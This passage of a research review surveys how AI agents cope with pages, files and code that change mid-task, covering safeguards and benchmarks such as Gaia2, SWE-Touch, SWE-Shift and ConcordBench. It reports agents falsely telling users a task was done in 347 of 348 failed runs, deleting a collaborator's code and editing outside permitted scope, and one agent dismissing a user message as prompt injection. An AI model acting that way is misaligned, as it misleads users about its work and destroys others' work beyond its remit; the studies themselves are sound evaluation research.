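Jiang and colleagues also built a safeguard, *pre-execution validation*, from two functions that browsers already provide. One reports changes to a page's structure, text and attributes (settings such as whether a button is disabled), and the other reports changes in the size of visible elements. The safeguard works as follows:

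1. The agent observes the page, and the safeguard starts both functions.
2. The model chooses an action while the browser records any changes, including those in embedded parts of the page.
3. Just before the action, the safeguard looks at the two lists of recorded changes.
4. If both lists are empty, it stops recording and lets the agent act.
5. If either list contains a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

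The safeguard was tested on one agent that had failed all 14 cases. Each case was run ten times and counted as failed if any run went wrong. Without the safeguard, the agent failed every case, even when the model's instructions included a warning about page updates. With the safeguard, it failed none. The warning was unlikely to help because the agent still chose an action from one observation and carried it out later.

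The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn, while reasoning took several seconds. A page can still change in the 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. If changes came at random times during a turn with ten seconds of planning, about one in 78 would fall in that gap. Jiang and colleagues also ran two stress tests with page updates timed to fall in the gap, and the agent went wrong in 2 of 1,000 trials in one test and 3 of 1,000 in the other.

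This safeguard compares the page in the browser with its earlier state, but doesn't check the server for changes to the underlying record. Suppose a colleague marks an order as cancelled while the agent has an older view of it open. If the page doesn't refresh itself, the browser registers no change and the agent ships the order. A version check on the server would catch this, provided the colleague's edit changed the order's version.

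Agents that operate a whole desktop can often check only a picture of the screen. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) built a safeguard that compares screenshots and the list of open windows just before each action. It caught every change to the windows in its tests, but almost none of the changes within a web page that left the picture identical. A picture can also mislead an agent when nothing has changed. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a desktop agent whose screenshot tool shows the target but not which window will receive a click there, so the click can go to the wrong window.

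### A page that never holds still

The rule "cancel on any recorded change" works poorly on a page like the Yahoo Finance quote, where the price changes every few seconds. Nearly every time the agent plans an action, the price will change before it can act. The safeguard then cancels the action, the agent looks again, and the price changes again. The agent may never act, even if it is only trying to open the help page.

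Quieter pages cause trouble over longer tasks. Suppose changes arrive at random, on average once every m seconds, and the agent plans for T seconds before each of n actions. The chance that it gets through all n without a cancellation is

P = e^(−nT/m).

If a page changes once a minute on average and the agent plans for ten seconds before each action, a single action goes through without interruption 85 percent of the time. A task of 20 actions does so less than 4 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real changes tend to come in bursts, often just after a page loads.

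The perfect score does not show that the protected agent finished its tasks, because Jiang and colleagues count wrong actions and do not report how many tasks it completed. An agent that never clicked anything would also have scored zero failures. Likewise, cancelling a login when its code has expired prevents the agent from submitting the dead code but leaves it logged out. If planning always takes longer than a code lasts, every new attempt will fail too.

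A more selective system could cancel an action only if the change affects it, or repair the action instead. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a controller that monitors the screen while the model reasons. Before committing to an action, the controller compares it with the latest observation. If everything still fits, it keeps the action. If only a detail is out of date, such as the position of a click or the code to type, it updates that detail. If the action itself no longer makes sense, it has the model decide again.

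One test has the agent click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, clicks aimed at the balloon's original position always missed and clicks aimed at its latest observed position always hit, though the model took the same time in both conditions. Updating positions or text in this way raised one model's success from 0 to at least 99 percent on three tasks, and a smaller model's from 0 to 69 percent. So an agent can often act correctly after a relevant change without thinking faster or starting over.

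The balloon is an easy case because the agent is told to click it wherever it goes. A price is harder because it can be a detail to update or a condition for acting. An agent filling in an expense form should enter the new price of $700, but an agent that may spend at most $600 should not update the amount and buy the ticket. The controller therefore needs to know what role the changed value played in the decision, which is harder to tell from a screen than where a balloon is. One of Chen and Wang's tasks, in which a trading signal reverses, requires a new decision for this reason.

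The model can also receive the change before it has finished deciding. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a method that adds each new observation to the model's context as it arrives, instead of waiting until after the next action. In a road-crossing game, this let the model revise its move while still reasoning and avoid a collision.

### When the clock runs during thinking

Many tests of agents pause the environment while the model thinks, which hides these failures. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps it running. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with email, chats, a calendar, shopping and other apps. Messages and other events arrive on their own schedule, and a slow answer uses up simulated time. A program checks every change the agent makes against a list of required changes. It doesn't check what the agent reads, though reading also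 takes simulated time.

The most relevant tasks here are the "Adaptability" and "Time" groups. In "Adaptability" tasks, something happens partway through that calls for a new plan. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she suggests another time. In "Time" tasks, the agent has to act on a deadline, such as by ordering a cab if colleagues haven't replied within three minutes. "Execution" tasks, which need a long series of changes in the right order, are a useful comparison. The scores below are for GPT-5, a 2025 model, at three levels of reasoning.

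| Reasoning level | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 carry out long tasks and revise its plans, but made it miss deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time on the simulated clock, GPT-5's "Time" score at the high reasoning level rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Both models still failed most of these tasks, so slowness was only part of the problem. Some tasks also need several actions at nearly the same moment, which the program running the agents could not fully handle.

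Newer models can still do badly when the environment keeps changing while they respond. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used games to compare GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a faster model that picks from a list of possible actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Delay matters far more in games than in most office work. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version of the phone benchmark, leaves out the "Time" tasks for now, apparently because they are among the hardest for current agents.

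When a screen keeps changing while an agent decides, the agent can fail because the changes confuse it or because the chance to act passes. Chen and Wang separated these causes by showing an agent the same changing screens under two conditions. The agent succeeded 96 percent of the time when the chance to respond lasted until it acted, and 29 percent when that chance could expire. In that test, seeing the changes did little harm, and most failures happened because the agent acted too late.

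The "Adaptability" tasks differ from the "Execution" tasks in more than the unexpected event, so their lower scores don't measure the effect of the event alone. *DynaWeave* (2026) addresses this by creating versions of the same task with and without a change partway through.

Froger and colleagues also gave their agents help that agents in shared environments often lack. Before each call to the model, the surrounding program added any waiting notifications to the model's input, and by default these covered all high-priority events. In the property example, the user had also said in advance what to do if the friend replied. The best model still completed only 42.1 percent of the "Adaptability" tasks.

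## Do coding agents notice and respect edits that people make while they work?

A programmer can edit a project while a coding agent is working on it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of real sessions and found that users changed code in 59.0 percent of them. The recordings come from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work with coding agents.

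The 59.0 percent figure doesn't show when people made their changes. Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the code that ended up in the project's history. People wrote all of it in 25.0 percent of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in 33.9 percent. These add up to 58.9 percent, so the 59.0 percent probably counts sessions in which a person wrote some of the final code, whether or not the agent was running then. Half the turns of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, last about 20 seconds or less, which leaves little time for an edit during a turn. But a person can also edit between turns, which makes what the agent read of that code earlier just as outdated.

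### Starting from an outdated copy

An earlier paper, *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), studied how agents recover from such changes. It calls an agent out of sync at time k when the agent's belief about the project, B_k, differs from the project's actual state, S_k. The agent has recovered when the two match again.

To build each test case, Guo and colleagues took a function from a public Python project and searched its history for an older version that made the current tests fail. They gave the agent the project with this outdated function in it and up to 30 turns to make the tests pass. The method produced 24,332 cases from 21 projects, and they tested seven models on 300 of them.

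Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, repairing 28.18 percent of the cases alone and 33.70 percent when it could question a second model that knew the answer. The agents rarely asked, using at most 4.86 percent of their turns for questions. GPT-4o mini repaired about 4 percent alone but 86.33 percent after receiving complete instructions at the start. The instructions covered both what had changed and how to fix it, so the result doesn't show how much each helped, but carrying out the repair was evidently not the main obstacle.

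These models date from 2024, so their scores can't be used to judge current agents. The agent in this test also starts after the change, so its score measures how well it repairs an inconsistency, not whether it would notice an edit made while it was working.

### When the person's edit is wrong

In SWE-Touch, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, a simulated person edits the code while the agent is working. The benchmark uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that check whether a repair works. The simulated person's edit is deliberately wrong. It looks plausible and touches the right part of the code, but conflicts with the repair the agent has been asked to make.

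The researchers ran three models on each task and looked for lines that the models had all read or changed, which gave them the parts of the code that mattered. A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, then wrote an edit there, on average seven changed lines. To validate an edit, let R be the original code, p the person's edit and f the known correct repair, and let V equal 1 if the tests for the bug pass and 0 if they fail. The edit had to satisfy

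V(R + p) = 0, V(R + f) = 1, V(R + p + f) = 0.

Of the 192 edits used, 150 met three conditions: the edit alone doesn't fix the bug, the known repair does, and the known repair no longer works once the edit is in place. An agent that writes the known repair and ignores the edit therefore fails. With the other 42 edits, the known repair could no longer be applied cleanly, so the third condition couldn't be tested. The remaining eight tasks had no usable edit and received only messages.

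When the agent read or changed the relevant code, the benchmark inserted the edit and sent a message in which the simulated user claimed to have made it. The benchmark did this up to three times per run with the same edit, so an agent that had removed the edit could find it restored. The messages grew more insistent each time.

In one task, a function in the web framework Django saves a renamed record to the wrong database. The fix is to specify the right database on one line. The inserted edit adds a check a few lines earlier that exits the function if the record is not in the default database. MiniMax M2.7 made the same fix as it had when working alone, but the tests still failed because the check exits the function before the corrected line in the situation the bug report described.

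The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
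| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss is 7.7 points. How well a model works alone doesn't reliably predict how much it loses. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max score about a point apart when nobody interferes, but almost eight points apart when somebody does. The top two models' losses are small, and ordinary variation between runs could account for much of them. GPT 5.5 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the edits.

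The leading models lost points on one of two harder collections of longer tasks. Tan and colleagues ran 25 tasks from each collection, twice per model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but lost 10 and 8 points respectively on DeepSWE. With so few tasks, those losses amount to five and four runs out of 50.

### The edit, the message and the interruption

An agent might fail here because the code is wrong, because a user tells it to keep that code, or just because it was interrupted. Tan and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

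Four of the models ran once with only the messages and once with only the edits. Messages alone changed the success rate by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, which looks like noise on 200 tasks. Edits alone lowered it for all four models, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. So most of the drop in success doesn't depend on a user pressing the agent to defer.

Announcing the edit didn't reliably help either. GLM 5.1 lost 4.0 points from silent edits and 1.5 from announced ones, but MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 from silent edits and 12.0 from announced ones. However, the announcement included an assurance that the change was correct, so a neutral notice might have worked better.

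To test whether the interruption itself lowered success, the researchers gave seven models a helpful edit, a small step towards the repair that didn't complete it. The average success rate fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits. The comparison is not quite fair, because the helpful edit arrived once and the conflicting one up to three times. For the four models that also received a single conflicting edit, the average loss was still 4.0 points, but MiniMax M2.7 accounted for three quarters of it. The helpful edit might also have helped the agents as much as the interruption hurt them, so a neutral edit would have been a cleaner control.

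### What the agents did with the wrong code

The researchers then examined all 526 runs in which a model failed after a conflicting edit, even though it could solve the same task alone. GPT 5.5 labelled each run in two separate calls that did not identify the model that had produced it, and a third call settled disagreements.

In 63.3 percent of these runs, the conflicting behaviour was still active in the final code. In 13.9 percent, the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6 percent it had made only part of the correction. Some of these runs would probably have failed without the edits. If a task counts as solved when most of a model's runs succeed, 215 cases went from solved to unsolved with the edits, and 71 went from unsolved to solved. A wrong edit seldom makes a bug easier to fix, so some of the changes in both directions were probably due to variation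 between runs.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two MiniMax models left the conflict in place in more than 70 percent of their failed runs, compared with 17.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 changed or removed the user's edit in 79.3 percent of its failed runs, and its most common fault was a wrong replacement. Across the nine models, those that challenged the edit more often tended to lose fewer points (a rank correlation of 0.80).

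An agent can also reject what a user says and still leave the user's code alone. In another Django task, the simulated user told Claude Opus 4.8 that the bug was already fixed. The agent took the message for a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants to take control of an agent, and ignored it. It re-verified only the line it had planned to change, although its repair depended on the whole function. It found that line unchanged and concluded that nobody had touched the code, but the user's edit was a few lines further down. The agent wrote the correct repair, and the final file contained that repair followed by three copies of the wrong block. The agent's own test then passed because it treated the wrong behaviour as the intended one.

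The simulated user is a weak point of the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote its messages, with instructions to be confident, mistaken and increasingly firm, and sometimes mixed up who had written what. In a run with GPT 5.5, the simulated user defended the inserted code in its first two messages, then called the same code redundant in the third and attributed it to the agent. In the run with MiniMax M2.7 described above, it ended by claiming credit for the agent's correct repair. Real colleagues get confused too, but probably not in this way. The benchmark also can't show how often real people make edits that defeat the task they have just assigned.

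### When the person's edit is right

Most people who edit a shared project presumably know what they are doing, and an agent then has to finish its task without destroying their work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, test this along with other changes that can happen mid-task. They run each test as follows:

1. The agent works on a task for a set number of actions.
2. The benchmark saves everything at that point, including the files, the conversation, the available tools and the counters.
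3. It restores the saved state twice. In one copy the agent carries on undisturbed, and in the other a change arrives.
4. Separate checks decide whether each copy succeeded.

The undisturbed copy shows whether the agent could have finished from that point. If it could and the other copy fails, the change is the likely cause, although some randomness in the model's output remains. Huang and colleagues call the result *paired success* when both copies succeed. They also count it as paired success if the agent completed the task before the change was due.

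The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. It introduces each change at nine different points, so each of the 17 systems faces 1,080 tests. All 17 did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra did best in both conditions, succeeding 67.35 percent of the time without a change and 24.79 percent after one. Its paired success was 20.34 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01 to 18.33 percent, and the weakest systems fell to about 1 to 4 percent.

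This drop can't be compared with the 7.7 points in SWE-Touch, because the scoring here is far stricter. A run counts only if it passes every applicable check. After a change, these include whether the agent completed the task, preserved other people's work, looked at the current state before its first edit, and looked again after its last one. If an agent passed each of five independent checks 80 percent of the time, it would pass all five in only 33 percent of runs. The disturbed copy also has more checks than the undisturbed one, which may account for part of the drop.

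Some of those requirements are debatable. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol put an item in the right place on a list, as a reviewer had asked, but failed because it also edited a test file outside the permitted scope. A reviewer might well have been pleased with the extra test. But requiring a fresh look before the first edit is requiring re-verification, and an agent that skips this and still gets the right result does so by luck.

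### People's edits and other changes

The overall drop also combines people's edits with very different events, such as a tool changing its interface or a cancelled order that has already taken effect. Agents handled people's code changes best. When a user had added valid code where the agent was about to work, Kimi-K3 reached 63.5 percent paired success and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.8 percent. When a collaborator had changed something that the agent's code depended on indirectly, GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3 percent.

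No system achieved a paired success when its evidence had become stale. In these scenarios, the code stays the same, but the agent's source of information about the task starts returning an outdated result. In one scenario, the task is to add the library joblib to a version report. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the source was outdated and switched back to the current one, but then edited the code without fetching anything from it. The code was correct, but the run failed because the agent hadn't checked the current source and had made an edit outside the permitted scope.

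That zero may partly reflect failures on the undisturbed copy, since paired success requires the agent to succeed there too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the undisturbed copy in both stale-evidence cases for which Huang and colleagues publish the full record. It also failed that copy in both published cases where a tool or session changes, the other kind of change on which all 17 systems scored zero. Such scenarios may be hard, or their checks very demanding, whether or not anything changes.

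The published records cover 24 cases, two for each kind of change, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. In eight of them, a user or collaborator changes code. The agent succeeded both with and without the change in four of these, failed both times in three, and succeeded only without the change in one. In the other 16 cases, it succeeded six times without the change and never with it. The sample is tiny, and the researchers used the same model to construct and check these cases, but the results suggest that people's edits account for less of the overall drop than changes to tools, requirements and evidence do.

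Huang and colleagues report their main results as single values without uncertainty intervals. The 120 scenarios come from only 23 snapshots of code, and nine tests of one scenario are not independent evidence, so small differences in the results are weak evidence that one system is better than another. Comparisons between the open models and those from OpenAI and Anthropic are even less reliable. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their makers' own coding apps at a very high reasoning setting, while the open models could write at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per response.

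### All 39 tests pass and the colleague's code is gone

The one case of the eight that GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of the collaborator's change again involves Django. Django keeps lists of instructions for changing a database and shortens them where one instruction cancels another. The agent had to make Django drop an instruction that adds an index if a later instruction removes the same index. While the agent worked, a collaborator added a shared rule for deciding when such instructions may cancel each other, consisting of an on/off setting and a function that other code could call.

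The agent found the new function and used it in its repair. Some steps later, it deleted both the function and the setting and compared the index names directly instead. All 39 of the task's original tests passed because they tested the requested repair, not the collaborator's addition. Only the benchmark's separate preservation check detected that the function was missing.

The agent's mistake was to treat the collaborator's code as scaffolding for its own repair. None of the safeguards described so far would have prevented this, because the agent's information was up to date. It had read the collaborator's code and built on it, and a version check would have passed because it was editing the current version of the file.

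The agent handled a similar situation well in Astropy, a library for astronomers. A maintainer had put the faulty code under a lock. The agent checked what had changed and who had changed it, reread the file, and fixed the code inside the locked part, leaving the maintainer's work intact. According to the records, the agent read the changed code before its first edit in all eight cases, so noticing a colleague's edit was not the difficulty, at least for this model.

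### A notice, a fresh look and a cleared history

Huang and colleagues tested whether five systems would do better if they were told about the change. The agent first received a notice that something had changed, then also a fresh view of the current state. In the last step, the benchmark also removed the conversation from before the change.

Together, the three steps raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, to between 10.89 and 17.54 percent. In four of the five systems, the largest gain came from the last step, clearing the conversation history, which added 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which gained slightly more from the fresh view (2.89 points) than from clearing the history (2.63). Old material in the conversation therefore seems to hurt performance even when the agent can see the new state, probably because of how models use their context.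 Because the researchers always added the steps in the same order, the gains don't show what clearing the history would achieve by itself. In ordinary work, clearing it may also remove the user's wishes along with outdated facts.

On these tasks, a larger token budget helped less than correcting what the agent had in view, even though the correction took far less compute. The standard budget was one million tokens for each copy, counting everything the model read and wrote after the save. Each doubling up to four million raised paired success by 0.79 to 2.67 points, but going from four to sixteen million added only 0.19 to 0.28 points. Even with sixteen million tokens, the five systems reached only 7.15 to 11.98 percent.

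The reported totals imply that none of the five models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest-scoring of the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, would have finished the budget test above 11.98 percent even with the smallest reported gains. How much a notice would help the strongest agents is unknown.

### Keeping or overriding

SWE-Touch rewards an agent for overriding a person's mistaken edit, and SWE-Shift rewards it for keeping valid work. Comparing an agent that undoes every edit a person makes with one that keeps them all shows how this difference affects the scores.

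| | Conflicting edits in SWE-Touch | Helpful edits in SWE-Touch | Valid edits in SWE-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes every edit | About the same score as alone | About the same score as alone | Fails |
| Keeps every edit | Usually fails | About the same score as alone | Passes the check that others' work survives |

SWE-Touch doesn't penalise an agent for undoing every edit people make, because it can complete the task without even the helpful ones. In the parts of SWE-Shift where people edit code, the edits are always valid, so an agent isn't penalised for keeping them all. A high score on one benchmark could therefore reflect a habit of undoing or keeping edits without judging them. To do well on both, an agent has to read each edit, work out what it is for, and test whether the task can succeed with it in place.

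Three models appear in both studies. In SWE-Touch, Kimi K2.6 still solved 87.2 percent of the tasks it usually solved alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro 81.5 percent and MiniMax M2.7 78.1 percent. The equivalent shares in SWE-Shift are much lower, at 34.6, 29.2 and 27.8 percent, but the models rank in the same order. This is consistent with a general ability to cope with other people's changes, though three models would rank the same way by chance one time in six.

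Both benchmarks also leave out asking the user, which a careful colleague might do first when an edit seems to defeat the task. In SWE-Touch, an agent that stopped to explain the conflict would have scored no better, and the simulated user it was talking to had instructions never to express doubt. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asks for clarification in only about 3 percent of its turns with real developers. Those developers interrupted it or pushed back after about half of their requests.

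## Why does an agent keep using an old value after the new one is available?

A language model remembers nothing of a task between one step and the next. Before each step, the program that runs the agent sends the model a transcript containing the request, every action so far and what the agent observed after each one. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* writes the transcript before step t as

C_t = (p, a_1, o_1, …, a_(t−1), o_(t−1)),

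where p is the request, a_i an action and o_i the observation that followed it. When the file or record behind an observation changes, nothing in the transcript marks the observation as expired. A file's contents from an hour ago are as readable as contents from a moment ago.

The model doesn't filter out the old text internally either. It draws on earlier text through a mechanism called *attention*. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that in standard attention, every earlier entry takes part in each calculation and nothing suppresses entries that no longer apply. Training can teach a model to favour later text, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

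An agent might act on an old value for three reasons. It may never have checked the value again, so the new one isn't in the transcript. In that case, checking again should solve the problem. It may have both values in the transcript and use the old one, in which case removing the old text should help. Or it may register the new value but keep a plan or conclusion that it had based on the old one. That outdated plan or conclusion could remain after both remedies.

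### Failing to look again

ConcordBench, the benchmark in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, has 40 tasks built from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each task runs as follows:

1. The benchmark saves the articles as files and alters one or more sentences that the answer depends on, for instance by changing a year or a name.
2. The agent searches the files and reads an altered sentence.
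3. The benchmark immediately restores the original sentence.
4. The agent answers, and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the original text.

The proposed remedy, Concord, is a program outside the model that records which file each observation came from. When a file changes slightly, Concord corrects the old text in the transcript. For larger changes, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to read the file again. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each model answered correctly.

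| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Restored, no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the old and new text before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Across the three models, 61 of 120 answers were wrong without a notice, 40 with one, and 15 when the agent had to view the change. Most of the errors therefore came from the agent not having seen the restored text. The records for GLM 5.2 also support this. After a notice, the model answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread a file, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. The agent chose whether to reread, so the two groups of tasks may also have differed in other ways.

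Concord's perfect score comes from a narrow test in which every change went through one editing tool that Concord monitored. The scores without Concord may also be higher than they would be on a company's private files, because the correct answers are facts from Wikipedia, which a model may know from its training.

Past success also makes agents less likely to check for changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail service, then silently changed one detail of the service and set a similar task. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field, so it stored an event with no participants.

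Agents could find the current documentation with one search. Agents new to the service searched it before their first write in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70 percent of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents that had succeeded earlier searched it before their first write in at most 6 percent of runs, whether or not the service had changed. With complete documentation, new agents succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 percent. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

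Agents with outdated experience did worse when they had more of it, succeeding 46 percent of the time after one earlier task and 26 percent after ten. Agents also copied good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the stored result, success rose from 46 to 88 percent because most agents repeated that step. In these tests the tool had changed, not a colleague's record, so the percentages don't apply to people's edits. But an agent that has just successfully read or edited a record has the same apparent reason not to check it again.

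### Both values in view

Some of these agents had the new information in the transcript and still didn't use it. Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49 percent of the time when the tool's definition listed the new field. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash identified a field that was no longer in the definition, but its reasoning continued, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Placement also affected the success rate, which was 99 percent when the documentation was in the message with the new task but only 54 to 55 percent when the same text was in the general instructions or the tool's description.

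Tests with lists of changing values isolate this effect because the model has nothing to look up. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a list that repeatedly updated the value of each of 46 categories, such as "visual art". They asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. On average, the models gave the latest value correctly 94 percent of the time when each category had three values, and 3 percent of the time when each had 300. All 39 models were better overall at recalling the first value than the latest.

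When the models got the latest value wrong, 56.1 percent of their errors were earlier values from the same category, and only 0.2 percent were values that had never appeared in the list. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) found that after a few updates, the wrong answers tend to be values from just before the current one, while after many updates they come from much further back. *Learning to Forget* found that telling a model to ignore earlier values helps only a little.

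Few records that people edit go through 300 versions during one task, so the 94 percent figure is more relevant to office work. A price that refreshes every few seconds could reach the higher version counts.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in ordinary conversations. They named it *state drift*, which occurs when the relevant fact is in the model's context but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. It answered 36 incorrectly, and judges based on two different models both classified 16 of those errors as drift, or 44 percent of the errors and about 5 percent of all the questions.

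Drift also includes errors where no fact has changed. In one conversation, a user describes a 5-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank at length and mentions in passing a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks the user has, the model answers two instead of three because it overlooks the least prominent one.

The classification is also uncertain. In a separate check of 12 errors, chosen to include many disputed cases, the automated judges had labelled six as drift. One human reviewer applied that label to one error, and another applied it to three. Even when the automated judges agreed that an error was drift, they could not agree on why the agent had used the wrong value.

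### Old notes and fresh reasoning

An agent's transcript may contain its own earlier reasoning as well as its observations. Reusing that reasoning can save the agent from working out the situation again, but the reasoning can go out of date too. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The full history stayed in the transcript, so the agent could always work out whether a file was locked.

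When the models chose commands without reasoning first, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file, as did 15.2 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's. Reasoning before each command reduced these rates to about 2 and 5 percent, even when the researchers deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's rate by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. When the task was twice as long, keeping it reduced the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent.

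In a second experiment, the researchers took 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then made the note wrong by announcing that the file's lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases. Removing the notes from the same histories reduced this to 10, so having an outdated note was worse than having none.

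In another 75 histories, the switch unlocked a file that the agent had noted as locked. Mouseli and Moayedi combined both sets to measure how far the announcement shifted the agent's choices in the right direction. The scores below are for the agents with notes, on a scale from 0 (no net response) to 1 (a full response).

| Model | No fresh reasoning | Fresh reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.33 |
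| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Fresh reasoning helped both models respond to the event, but it was far from reliable. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had also changed earlier, which suggests the model confused the announcements. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements in order reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

Fan and colleagues found no such benefit from reasoning. On 50 questions that required combining several conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 84 percent correctly without reasoning and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the tasks differ. Working out whether a lock is open after two switches takes a short calculation, whereas counting fish tanks requires finding every mention of one. Reasoning helps with the calculation, but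 a model can still reason from an incomplete list.

### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

Suppose a shopper orders 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. Later, the shopper reduces the order to 7 a week. An assistant that has kept the old result will give the two-week total as 20 instead of 14. This example comes from StateMemBench, a set of simulated conversations. Fan and colleagues built each conversation around a known cause of drift because the judges couldn't identify what caused it.

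On the 72 questions that required recalculating a result in this way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 5.6 percent of the time with the whole conversation in its prompt. This figure is a poor guide to how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers kept only conversations that usually misled a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the instructions gave a more useful result. On a mixed set of 60 questions, asking the model to list each relevant change in order and recalculate anything that depended on it raised accuracy by 15 to 32 points more than asking for a plain summary of the same maximum length. The recalculation prompt also included an instruction to prefer later values, so some of the gain may come from choosing the right value.

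The dependency can be harder to spot when nobody states it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent knows that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. review is possible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon but doesn't mention the review, so the agent may update the user's availability and still book the meeting.

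Wang and colleagues built a memory system that records which conclusions depend on which facts. On 50 cases they wrote themselves, it identified the conclusions and plans affected by a change better than their own rebuild of a rival system did. Its lead was 6.9 points when the consequence was one step away and 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away. This suggests that longer chains need explicit tracking, but the test compared memory systems and didn't measure how often an ordinary agent leaves a conclusion unrevised. Concord can correct a file's text in the transcript, but it doesn't revise a summary or plan that the agent based on the old text.

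An agent can act wrongly even when it has the current value. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table showing whether each file was locked directly before the command. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still aimed 32 of its 101 attempts at locked files. With reasoning instead of the table, it did so in 3 of 52. In the main test without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files didn't come from an outdated value, because the last stated value, "locked", was still correct.

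### From small models to large ones

Mouseli and Moayedi found that reasoning reduced violations in every Qwen3 model they tried, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested outdated notes only on the two main models, which come from the same developer. Many stronger agents reason before acting by default, so the results without reasoning apply mainly to agents that skip it to save time. It is unknown how often a stronger agent that reasons would still follow an outdated note.

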